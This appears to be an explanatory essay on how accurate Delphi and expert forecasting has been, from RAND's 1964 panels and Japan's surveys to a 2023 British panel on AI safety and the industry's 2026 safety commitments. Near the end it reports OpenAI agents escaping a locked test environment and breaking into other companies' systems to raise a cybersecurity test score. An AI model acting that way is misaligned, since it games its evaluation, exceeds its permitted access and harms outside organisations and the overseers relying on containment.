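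Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the IDEA protocol on forecasts. Seventy-six people in eight groups estimated fourteen quantities concerning the Great Barrier Reef before anyone had measured them. The group averages were almost always better than the individual estimates, and the second round improved on the first. Because all the groups followed the protocol, the study can't show whether talking works better than exchanging written reasons. Comparisons of Delphi with nominal groups, which also talk between estimates, are inconclusive too. Of the six that Rowe and Wright list, two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference.

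### Sackman's critique and the replies

By the early 1970s hundreds of Delphi studies had been published, and Sackman suspected that the results of most were unreliable. In a 1974 report, which became the book *Delphi Critique* the following year, he compared Delphi with the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He found that facilitators seldom reported margins of error, described how they had chosen their experts, or repeated a study with a new panel. He argued that calling Delphi merely a tool would not exempt it from such testing, because a questionnaire, unlike a ruler, is reliable only under the conditions in which someone has tested it.

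Sackman argued that the consensus was an artefact. He compared it to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people sit in a dark room and watch a fixed point of light that seems to drift. Alone, they give very different estimates of how far it moves, but once they hear one another's estimates, they converge within a few rounds. The comparison illustrates well how people are drawn toward the median. But Dalkey's students were estimating figures that had right answers, and on balance they got closer to them, whereas Sherif's subjects had no real movement to discover.

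Sackman also charged that experts forecast no better than anyone else. He asked his own graduate students to rank the automation forecasts from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study by expected date, and their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the panel's. He also cited a 1972 Canadian study in which 25 housewives and 26 experts gave very similar forecasts about communication services in the home. Similar answers don't show that the groups were equally accurate, and the housewives were arguably experts on home services too. There is also some evidence that expertise helps. In a 1971 experiment that Rowe and Wright cite, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on other questions.

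Sackman also thought the answers were snap judgments. He timed himself as a panelist and finished a 207-item questionnaire in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per item. Yet Dalkey's students had done best with about 30 seconds per question, though Dalkey warned against applying this result to technology forecasts.

The objection most relevant to accuracy is that the early experiments were unfair to meetings. Dalkey chose discussion leaders at random, and Campbell's discussion groups had no leader and were given a fixed time for each indicator. Campbell also never checked whether extending the existing trend would have predicted the indicators as well as his panels did. Sackman mentions a 1970 experiment by Farquhar on a complex software estimate, in which the face-to-face group did substantially better than the Delphi group. Rowe and Wright do not include this experiment in their list of comparisons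 with meetings.

The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue in 1975 to replies to Sackman's critique. Helmer called it a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were badly run but said that critics should not confuse the method with its poor applications. His point is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence that a well-run study forecasts accurately. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the purpose of Delphi, which was to help people form judgments where no data existed. A facilitator who accepts this defence can't also present the final medians as reliable predictions. Sackman wanted institutions to drop the method until experiments had vindicated it, but they did not, and RAND still uses it.

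### Students and almanacs

Sackman and later supporters of Delphi largely agree that many experiments on the method are weak evidence of how well it works for real forecasts. Sackman wrote that almanac questions and long-range forecasts had little in common except that people can hold opinions about both. Rowe and Wright, who recommend Delphi, complain that experimenters tested a poor version of it, mostly using students, artificial tasks and feedback without reasons. They expect a proper Delphi with real experts to do better, and it may, but few experiments have tested this.

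The difference between recalling and forecasting could matter a good deal. When students estimate a figure from the past, some of them know related facts that feedback can spread to the others, but nobody on a panel has seen the answer to a question about 2045. In a 1975 experiment by Brockhoff, Delphi was more accurate than meetings on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, though the forecasts may have been harder. Most experiments with forecasts, such as Campbell's, covered short periods for which trends and recent data were available. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment on long-term problems in which markets and Delphi performed equally well, but a comparison with markets doesn't show what the extra rounds contributed.

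Long-range studies whose forecast dates have passed, including the 1964 study, provide actual forecasts by experts. But they rarely have a comparison group that answered only once, so even an accurate final median does not show whether the panel would have been just as accurate after the first round.

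## Old long-range forecasts checked against events

Gordon and Helmer's panels finished their work in early 1964, and Japan's national technology surveys have used the Delphi method since 1971. Most of the dates the panels named have now passed, as have many of those in the surveys. Both groups of experts forecast communications better than energy. Their overall success rate depends heavily on the rule for counting a forecast as right.

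### The RAND forecasts of 1964

Gordon and Helmer ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, and on average 14 or 15 people answered each one. Participants included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Few people answered all four questionnaires, and between 36 and 53 per cent of participants, depending on the panel, answered only one.

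For most questions, panellists estimated the year by which an event would have an even chance of happening. The population panel estimated birth and death rates instead, and the war panel estimated the probability of another major war within 10 and within 25 years. The weapons panel gave two dates for each weapon, one assuming current policy and one assuming a crash programme, and then a final date that allowed for the chance of a crash programme.

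| Forecast | Median | Middle half of the answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat's satellites covered the globe in 1969 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Partly true: software sets prices and schedules in many firms, but does not plan national economies |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station in the next sixty years |
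| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Language models reached this level in the 2020s |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Experimental implants let paralysed people control computers, but do not make anyone cleverer |
| Military force on the Moon | Never | 1999–never | None |
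| Another major war within 25 years | 20 or 25% | – | No world war by 1989 |

Gordon and Helmer put the chance of a major war at 25 per cent in their summary and 20 per cent in their comments. No such war happened, but a single outcome cannot show whether either figure was right. The report also does not define "major war", and the American war in Vietnam was escalating as it came out.

The most accurate forecasts concerned projects already under way. The space panel's list is ordered by median date, with the first Moon landing between events dated 1968 and 1970. Apollo 11 landed in 1969. Gordon and Helmer attributed the panel's close agreement about the next fifteen years to the space programme's firm timetable. The panel assumed progress would continue at the same pace beyond that timetable. It expected a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on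 Mars by 2000. But NASA's budget fell sharply in the late 1960s, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972.

Many of the weapons forecasts also depended on what governments would choose to pay for. For more than half the weapons, the panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait. The panel also forecast fairly effective ground-launched defences against intercontinental missiles by 1984. The United States opened one missile-defence site of this kind in 1975 and closed it within months, partly because an attacker could overwhelm it.

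Money was only part of the problem with machine intelligence, since nobody knew how hard the task was. The automation panel expected grammatically correct machine translation between 1974 and 1979, but fluent translation came into wide use only in the late 2010s. The panel's forecast for the IQ test got worse between the last two rounds. After the facilitators clarified the question, the median moved from 1995 to 1990. The middle half of the answers no longer reached the 2020s, when language models passed this level, so the narrower range was not a sign of better knowledge.

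The same panel did well on information services. It expected computers to look up legal information by the late 1970s, and the legal database Lexis opened in 1973. It also expected office automation to displace a quarter of the work force at about the same time. The machines did arrive, but office employment was still growing. One respondent had objected that levels of technology and employment were unrelated.

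In the first round, members of the automation panel suggested pocket-sized high-speed computers for individuals and a permanent telephone number for each person. Neither is among the 25 developments in the published results, so scoring only the final forecasts misses some of the panel's best ideas.

Gordon and Helmer also asked three panels for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident that an event would have happened. For events with a median date no later than 2000, this year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the median. At that ratio, fusion power, with a median 22 years ahead, would have a 90 per cent date about 40 years ahead, or 2004. The 90 per cent dates would be 2011 for both weather control and the IQ test, 1991 for grammatical machine translation, and 2000 for a permanent lunar base. All five dates passed without the event. A well-calibrated panel would miss one such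 date in ten, so a few misses prove little, but these five suggest that the panels were too confident.

### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan has run a Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971, asking experts to look some thirty years ahead. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, took over with the fifth survey in 1992. The panels are very large by Delphi standards. According to NISTEP (1994), the fifth survey's questionnaires went to about 3,000 experts.

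Each topic is a short description of a development, such as the "practical use of effective measures against cancer metastasis". The experts judge how important it is, when it will happen and what would help it happen. They answer in two rounds, and the second has a modest effect. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, by Yokoo and Koshiba, found that the second round delayed the expected date by two or three years for about 20 per cent of topics and brought the experts' opinions closer together.

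NISTEP has repeatedly checked the old topics. For the ninth survey, in 2009, twelve expert panels sorted the topics of the first five surveys into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. About 70 per cent were at least partly realised, as Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* That figure is less impressive when full and partial success are separated. The table gives the size of each survey, from Yokoo, and its results after about twenty years, from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

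| Survey | Topics | Responses | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey. Worse forecasting is only one possible explanation, since the later surveys contained more basic science and the assessors may have become stricter. The set of topics assessed also varied. According to NISTEP, the first official check of the 1971 survey covered only 530 of its 644 topics, including those due before 1991.

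A more serious limitation is that the assessors did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because they often could not tell exactly when something had happened. A development expected in 1985 that happened in 2008 therefore counted as a success. The 70 per cent figure would have been the same if the experts had given completely different dates. It shows that the surveys contained many developments that eventually happened, which is useful to a planner, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the experts' dates were right.

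Yokoo reports high rates of full or partial success in health, life science, the environment and security, and low rates in transport and energy. Information technology had an especially high rate of full success. Cost was a common obstacle in energy, transport and construction. In medicine, the assessors attributed more than three-quarters of the failures to technical problems.

Forecasts about computing were often right about the service but wrong about the technology that would provide it. The 1971 survey included a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels, expected by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks, expected by 1987. The 1992 survey added electronic libraries with searchable text and film by 2005, and virtual spaces that distant members of the public could share. The assessors counted all of these as realised at least in part, though no survey had used the word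 "internet". Topics that named a particular technology were much easier to get wrong. The 1992 experts expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to cover almost every country by 2004, but other technology replaced ISDN.

The AI forecasts are harder to judge. The 1992 experts expected AI technology that imitates the brain's thought process by 2017. At the end of 2009, about three years before the breakthrough in deep learning, the assessors called this partly realised and listed it among the topics that had arrived more than five years early. It is hard to know what would have counted as a failure. By contrast, the assessors marked programming by voice, which the 1977 experts had expected by 1996, as unrealised for lack of need. Programmers can now direct coding models in ordinary speech, so a new assessment might well differ.

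Two of Yokoo's medical examples show opposite errors. In the sixth survey, experts expected the cloning of livestock from body cells by 2015. They had answered just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Yokoo sees this as a weakness of reporting the median, which can hide the opinion of a far-sighted minority. By contrast, effective treatment to stop cancers from spreading stayed about the same number of years away. The 1977 survey forecast it by 1993, the 1982 survey by 1999 or 2003, the 1987 survey by 2002 or 2005, and the 1992 survey by 2007 or 2011. (The last three give two dates because they put the topic in two fields.) In the ninth survey, experts expected the technique by 2023 and its general use by 2032. A date that keeps moving back like this probably means "not soon" more than it reflects an estimate of the remaining work.

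The surveys may also influence the events they forecast. *Overview of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (NISTEP, 2024) says that funding bodies and ministries can use the results when they set research goals. The survey, which ran from 2022 to 2024, therefore covers technologies that Japan should start promoting now. Yokoo found that topics the experts had rated less important were generally less likely to come true. The experts may have recognised what mattered, or the topics they rated as important may have received more money.

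Gordon and Helmer pointed out in 1964 that a forecast which affects its own outcome can still be correct. Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a probability *x* changes its chance to 0.3 + 0.4*x*. A panel that publishes 50 per cent will be exactly right, since 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. Someone who scores the panel later will give it credit for foresight, although part of the result came from its influence.

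The assessment method has since improved. For topics from the fifth to seventh surveys, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes how researchers searched for published evidence of each apparent success. When they could not judge a topic objectively, they consulted a network of experts, then made the final decision in meetings.

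### How the scoring changes the result

The best-known review of old technology forecasts covers a list from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named a hundred innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Their list did not come from a Delphi study. Richard Albright later asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast separately on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

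Results varied widely by field around that average. The judges accepted 81 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications but only 18 per cent in aerospace. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) suggests looking for technologies whose capabilities keep growing while their costs fall. Falling costs let more people experiment, and their work keeps the trend going. Computing had such a trend for decades, whereas human hibernation, one of the worst-rated forecasts, had none. The difference also fits the RAND forecasts, which did well on information services but not on lunar bases. But cost trends are easier to recognise afterwards, and they do not show which social effects will follow.

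Albright's judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, mainly because the wording was vague. They agreed easily about direct broadcasts from satellites to homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The 1964 science panel's question about personality-changing drugs is still hard to score, even in the reworded form that brought the median to 1983. The antidepressant Prozac reached the American market a few years later and millions of people took it, but a judge could reasonably say that it treats an illness without changing personality. People who already know about Prozac may also read the forecast more generously than its writers intended. Judges can reduce this bias, though not eliminate it, by agreeing on exact criteria first and rating separately.

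Scorers have even more freedom when forecasts are partly realised. Across the five Japanese surveys in the table, an average of 19 per cent of topics were fully realised and 53 per cent partly. The same assessments give a success rate of 19 per cent if only full realisation counts, 72 per cent if partial realisation counts equally, and about 45 per cent if it counts as half. A reader therefore learns very little from the statement that "70 per cent of the forecasts came true" without knowing the scoring rule.

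Near misses need a rule too. One option is to divide the error by the horizon:

relative error = (actual year − forecast year) / (forecast year − year of the forecast)

Satellite communication came one year later than the RAND panel forecast, on a horizon of four years, which is an error of 0.25. If we take 2023 as the year when machines passed the IQ test, that event came 33 years late on a horizon of 26, an error of about 1.3. Dividing the delay by the horizon is fairer than using a fixed allowance of, say, five years, which would be strict for a forecast about 2010 and very lenient for one about 1968. But this error cannot be calculated for events that have not happened. Leaving them out of the average drops the worst misses, such as fusion power, and makes the panel look more accurate than it was.

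Even a well-defined success rate needs a baseline. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's list, so we can't tell which forecasts were obvious at the time. Older predictions allow some comparison. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that less than half of the predictions by Americans in that period had come true or were coming true. Experts were hardly more accurate than others, and predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The Japanese surveys' rate of 70 per cent is higher, but their topics may have been easier. A fair test would give the same list to laypeople, or to experts who answer only once, and score everyone's dates the same way.

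We can check forecasters' calibration without an outside group if they stated their confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser instead infers their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. The hundred "very likely" innovations on the main list were supposed to be more likely than these, so they must each have been given a probability above 83 per cent. Only about 45 per cent were judged accurate, so Kahn and Wiener were greatly overconfident. The argument depends on taking a rough remark about betting odds literally, but even a much lower reading of "very likely" would leave a large gap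 between their confidence and their accuracy.

*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, argues that forecasts should help planners separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, and that even inaccurate forecasts can do this. This partly defends the RAND study, which warned planners about several dangers without dating them precisely. But a planner who relies on a narrow range of dates needs to know how often such ranges have contained the actual date.

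### Accuracy over longer horizons

Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon lengthens, though the rate depends on the subject. In 1964, the median expert on the RAND panel expected a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, about a sixth below the actual figure of 6.1 billion. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion, which was only about 4 per cent too high. The later forecasters had sixteen more years of data and a shorter period to predict. Such comparisons are rare because many old forecasts are too vague to check. Open Philanthropy also notes that the agencies that originally measured a quantity may no longer measure it reliably by the forecast date.

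In the Japanese surveys, topics that experts expected early came true more often, but this does not establish the same decline in accuracy with time. A topic due after ten years had more time to come true before the assessment than one due after twenty-five. Because the assessors ignored the dates, the difference would appear even if near and distant forecasts were equally accurate. Some distant forecasts were also too cautious. At the end of 2009, the assessors found that 29 of 46 life-science topics expected after 2010 had already happened at least in part.

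A better test is to ask for probabilities of the same event over several time horizons. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts and well-informed generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. This was not a Delphi study. The forecasters estimated how likely particular countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a verifiable test explosion, and how likely national borders were to change. The nuclear question is much easier to resolve than most of the RAND or Japanese topics.

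Specialists were more accurate than generalists about the spread of nuclear weapons, but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster with the horizon for borders, where specialists had no short-term advantage. This suggests that expert knowledge can remain useful for decades in some fields, and that a panel's short-range record is a reasonable guide to which ones. The evidence is thin, though. Tetlock and colleagues mention small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think. They also chose subjects that change slowly, where between 5 and 25 per cent of cases changed over 25 years, so the results may not apply to a technology that changes within months.

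The specialists' advantage also depended on how history turned out. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the advantage grew, but it disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war before 2022. A single event that might easily have gone the other way can therefore change how accurate a forecaster appears.

Forecasts over several horizons can at least be checked for consistency before anyone knows the outcome. If an event has the same probability *f* in every period, and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is:

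P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1 per cent chance each year becomes about 63 per cent over a century, but people often underestimate how quickly such risks add up. The RAND war panel avoided this mistake. Its median was 10 per cent for the first ten years, which implies 1 − 0.9^2.5, or about 23 per cent, over twenty-five. The report gives the panel's own twenty-five-year figure as 20 per cent on one page and 25 per cent on another.

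## A British study of computing in 2040: unsafe AI, rivalry and lost truth

In 2023, a British panel of twelve forecast how computing would change by 2040. Weir, Dyson and colleagues (2024) reported in *Interlinked Computing in 2040* that all twelve expected competition between states and between firms to make developers cut corners on AI safety. The researchers, from universities in Lancaster and Manchester, had set out to study the effects of linking computer systems that belong to different organisations. But the interviews coincided with a surge of media interest in generative AI, and every interviewee treated AI as the leading concern.

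### How the panel worked

The team found its experts by snowballing, in which early recruits lead researchers to later ones. Recruitment began with futurists whom the lead author, Charles Weir, knew personally, and took several months. Five of the twelve panel members were futurists, three of whom specialised in marketing, retail or retail finance. The others were a researcher on smart electricity grids, a specialist in smart buildings, a journalist who covers smartphones, the technology chiefs of two software companies, the head of a technology start-up, and a professor and public strategist. Ten of the twelve had at least thirty years' experience. Helmer would have liked the panel's breadth, but none of the descriptions mentions work on AI safety, and people recruited through one another may share the same assumptions.

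After two pilot interviews, the researchers spoke to nine experts for about an hour each. They asked which technologies would matter most, what might go wrong when systems depend on one another, who would be accountable, and what the solutions might be. Two researchers separately labelled the themes in the transcripts, then compared their findings. The team wrote 36 forecasts, published them online as *Interlinked Computing* in July 2023, and sent them to the experts for comment.

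All nine experts took part again, so dropout cannot explain any of the agreement. Six filled in the questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed the other three because of technical problems with it. Three newcomers joined at this stage, two by interview and one by questionnaire.

Weir and colleagues call this "a form of Delphi study", and they need the qualification because nobody revised a rating after seeing the others' answers. Participants answered open questions in the first round and commented on statements in the second. The study therefore has no measure of convergence or stability, and the experimental evidence that revision can improve accuracy hardly applies to it. The counts of agreement also depend partly on the judgment of the researcher who coded the second-round comments, some of which came from conversations.

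### Five forecasts out of 36

The team chose five forecasts to report, aiming for a cross-section that would interest people who work with digital technology. Its published fractions exclude experts who had no opinion, but the table includes them.

| Forecast for 2040 | Published count | Disagreed | No opinion | Agreed, as a share of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition will have led to corners being cut in safe AI | 12/12 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
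| Quantum computing will have limited impact | 3/7 | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| People will own and trade public web assets through digital tokens | 10/10 | 0 | 2 | 83% |
| Truth will be harder to tell from fiction | 8/10 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Accidents will be harder to tell from attacks | 5/7 | 2 | 5 | 42% |

More experts rejected the quantum forecast than accepted it, yet it appears among the study's findings. Part of the disagreement may come from the wording. The experts judged the statement that quantum processing would be "only just being used" in 2040. Some who disagreed expected it to arrive earlier, but others expected little use, which fits a forecast of limited impact quite well.

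All ten experts with an opinion on tokens agreed. Most of the interviewees who brought up blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, had dismissed it as a source of major change, but the two views are compatible because a token is a transferable record of ownership that can work without a blockchain. One member expected big legal fights over such trading.

The forecast about truth rests on AI's ability to mass-produce doubtful content. One expert said this was already happening, citing Chinese information warfare in Taiwan, and could not see a solution by 2040. Another imagined a cold war between AI systems that make fakes and AI systems that detect them. Several worried about Western democracy, and one thought populist politicians would spread conspiracy theories about technology itself to win over people on the margins of society. One expert thought better AI might solve the problem.

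Only the forecast about accidents and attacks came directly from the study's original subject. When several organisations' systems depend on one another, a fault in one can spread to the rest, and each organisation may not share its information. Investigators then struggle to find the root cause, so they cannot tell whether somebody attacked the system or it failed on its own.

Weir and colleagues set no consensus criterion beyond "at least some agreement" among the twelve experts. On the published fractions, the forecasts about safe AI, tokens and truth would meet a 75 per cent cut-off, but the forecast about truth would fail if the total included the two members without an opinion. Even the unanimous result is weaker evidence of wider opinion than it looks. If 22 per cent of all futurists disagreed with a statement, a random sample of twelve would still agree unanimously about one time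 in twenty, and a snowball sample is likely to be less varied than a random one.

The researchers cite the good ratings that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts as evidence that such forecasting can work. But those forecasts were about which technologies would exist, and the earlier record gives little reason for confidence in forecasts of how states and companies will behave under pressure.

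### From competition to disaster

The forecast about unsafe AI covers rivalry between states, such as the United States and China, and between big technology companies. The experts often named states rather than companies as the driver. In The Conversation's *The top risks from technology that we'll be facing*, members of the team argue that countries' desire for a competitive edge in AI encourages developers to take risks, and that the complexity of AI systems can then hide the resulting mistakes. In their example, shortcuts in testing leave an error in the control systems of cars built after 2025. On a particular date, large numbers of cars start to behave erratically and kill many people around the world.

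Regulation could break this chain, but several panel members doubted that it would. One expected laws to come only after the event, or never. Others pointed to the difficulty of regulating politically powerful organisations, which Weir and colleagues call regulatory capture. The term normally has a narrower meaning, that a regulator has come to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Most experts also expected AI to grow exponentially, which would give legislators even less time to catch up.

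The argument is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it. The main quotation supporting the role of states is about "the weaponization of code" as a source of economic opportunity. That may explain why states compete, but it has nothing to do with how carefully anyone tests an AI system.

A bigger problem is that the paper's closing summary overstates this forecast. The twelve experts agreed that corners would be cut. The summary gives their forecast as "Cutting corners in AI safety will have led to major disasters", with the same count of 12/12, although the body of the paper makes clear that the panel had not agreed on that. The summary also changes the forecast about accidents, so that organisations with "less ability" to distinguish them from attacks become "unable" to do so. Readers who turn straight to the conclusions will therefore get a more alarming account than the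 panel gave.

Accounts for the public were more cautious. Lancaster University's press release, *Misinformation and irresponsible AI*, reports that "many" experts were concerned that corners could be cut, whereas in the paper all twelve expected this. The article in The Conversation says that competition "could lead to disasters". A reader could therefore find four claims of different strength attributed to the same twelve people: many fear shortcuts, all expect them, shortcuts could cause disasters, and all expect disasters.

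The experts disagreed about how bad the consequences might be. Two, a futurist and a consultant on retail finance, thought it reasonable to expect an incident by 2040 in which irresponsible use of AI kills a million people. Others disagreed, though several suggested there might be many smaller incidents, with perhaps ten thousand deaths each. Weir and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so it is unclear whether "reasonable" meant likely or merely possible. A 1 per cent chance of a million deaths would be a very serious risk, but someone who gave that estimate would still not expect the incident to happen. The paper also does not include the experts' reasons for choosing a million or ten thousand, so readers cannot tell whether the two sides disagreed about AI capability, safeguards or what counts as a single incident.

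The panel also considered remedies. Eleven of twelve supported safety legislation combined with safety rules for the AI that governments buy. All eleven who had an opinion wanted more expertise from the social sciences, and all ten who had one wanted degree courses that combine technical subjects with law. Support was weaker, at five of seven, for "ambient accountability", which means building safety audits and checks on results into the software. One sceptic thought it was far too late for that kind of control. The researchers themselves also recommended investing in responsible development methods and in fact-checking, but gave no count of support for either.

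The near-unanimous support for legislation seems to conflict with the panel's account of the problem. Some members argued that national laws would do little in a global market because countries have different interests, and that large companies would bend the rules in their favour. An expert can favour a law without expecting it to work, and the count of 11/12 does not show how many supporters expected legislation to succeed and how many only thought it worth trying. The count also combines legislation with government purchasing, so the support for each is unknown.

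### Safety commitments since the forecast

By late 2026, there was good evidence that competition had weakened at least one important safety commitment. In September 2023, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

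Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as the policy's most significant yet. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is close to the mechanism the British panel described.

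Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the company's reasoning at greater length. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument may be right about the overall risk, but any developer near the front could use it, and if they all did, none would ever pause alone.

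Some commitments to delay remain. Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it promises to delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation the panel had in mind. In such cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. In exchange, the new policy requires regular public reports on risk, some of which outside experts will review.

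It is debatable whether this amounts to cutting corners. Anthropic removed a promise about what it would do in future, and nobody has shown that it skipped a particular test or safeguard as a result. A defender could add that a modest promise the company will keep is worth more than one it would probably break. But the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals did, and the company gave it up before the difficult situation had arrived.

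A company can also loosen a safety rule for reasons unrelated to competition. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded some sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to cover. It said this was because the relevant dangers did not depend much on employees stealing a model. Counting every relaxed rule as support for the forecast would therefore exaggerate the evidence.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reserved the right in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and linked this to pressure to stay ahead. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient testing. If the newspaper's sources were right, this would be a better example of skimping on safety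 than Anthropic's change of policy, but outsiders would find their account difficult to check.

The evidence on states is less direct. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how the US military pressed AI companies to loosen their restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and this competition between firms made it harder to refuse. But the dispute was about permitted uses, whereas the forecast is about how developers build safe AI.

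### The calls to slow down

In the second half of 2026, many people inside the leading companies asked for the AI race to slow down, and an incident at OpenAI gave them an example of the danger. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

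A week later, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who signed. The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). A passage reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* describes "each company—and country" as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, like the panel, therefore saw rivalry both between companies and between countries.

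In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace.

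Competition law is one obstacle to such agreements. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the public would clearly benefit. Amodei likewise wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement,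 according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

Statements of this kind are weak evidence, because a company can call for limits on everyone while racing as fast as before. Delays are better evidence, because the company gives something up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) revealed that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the details in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly to improve security and alignment, with no incident behind it. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore slowed down alone, nine months after it had stopped promising to. OpenAI's pause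 in July was also unilateral, though it came after a failure.

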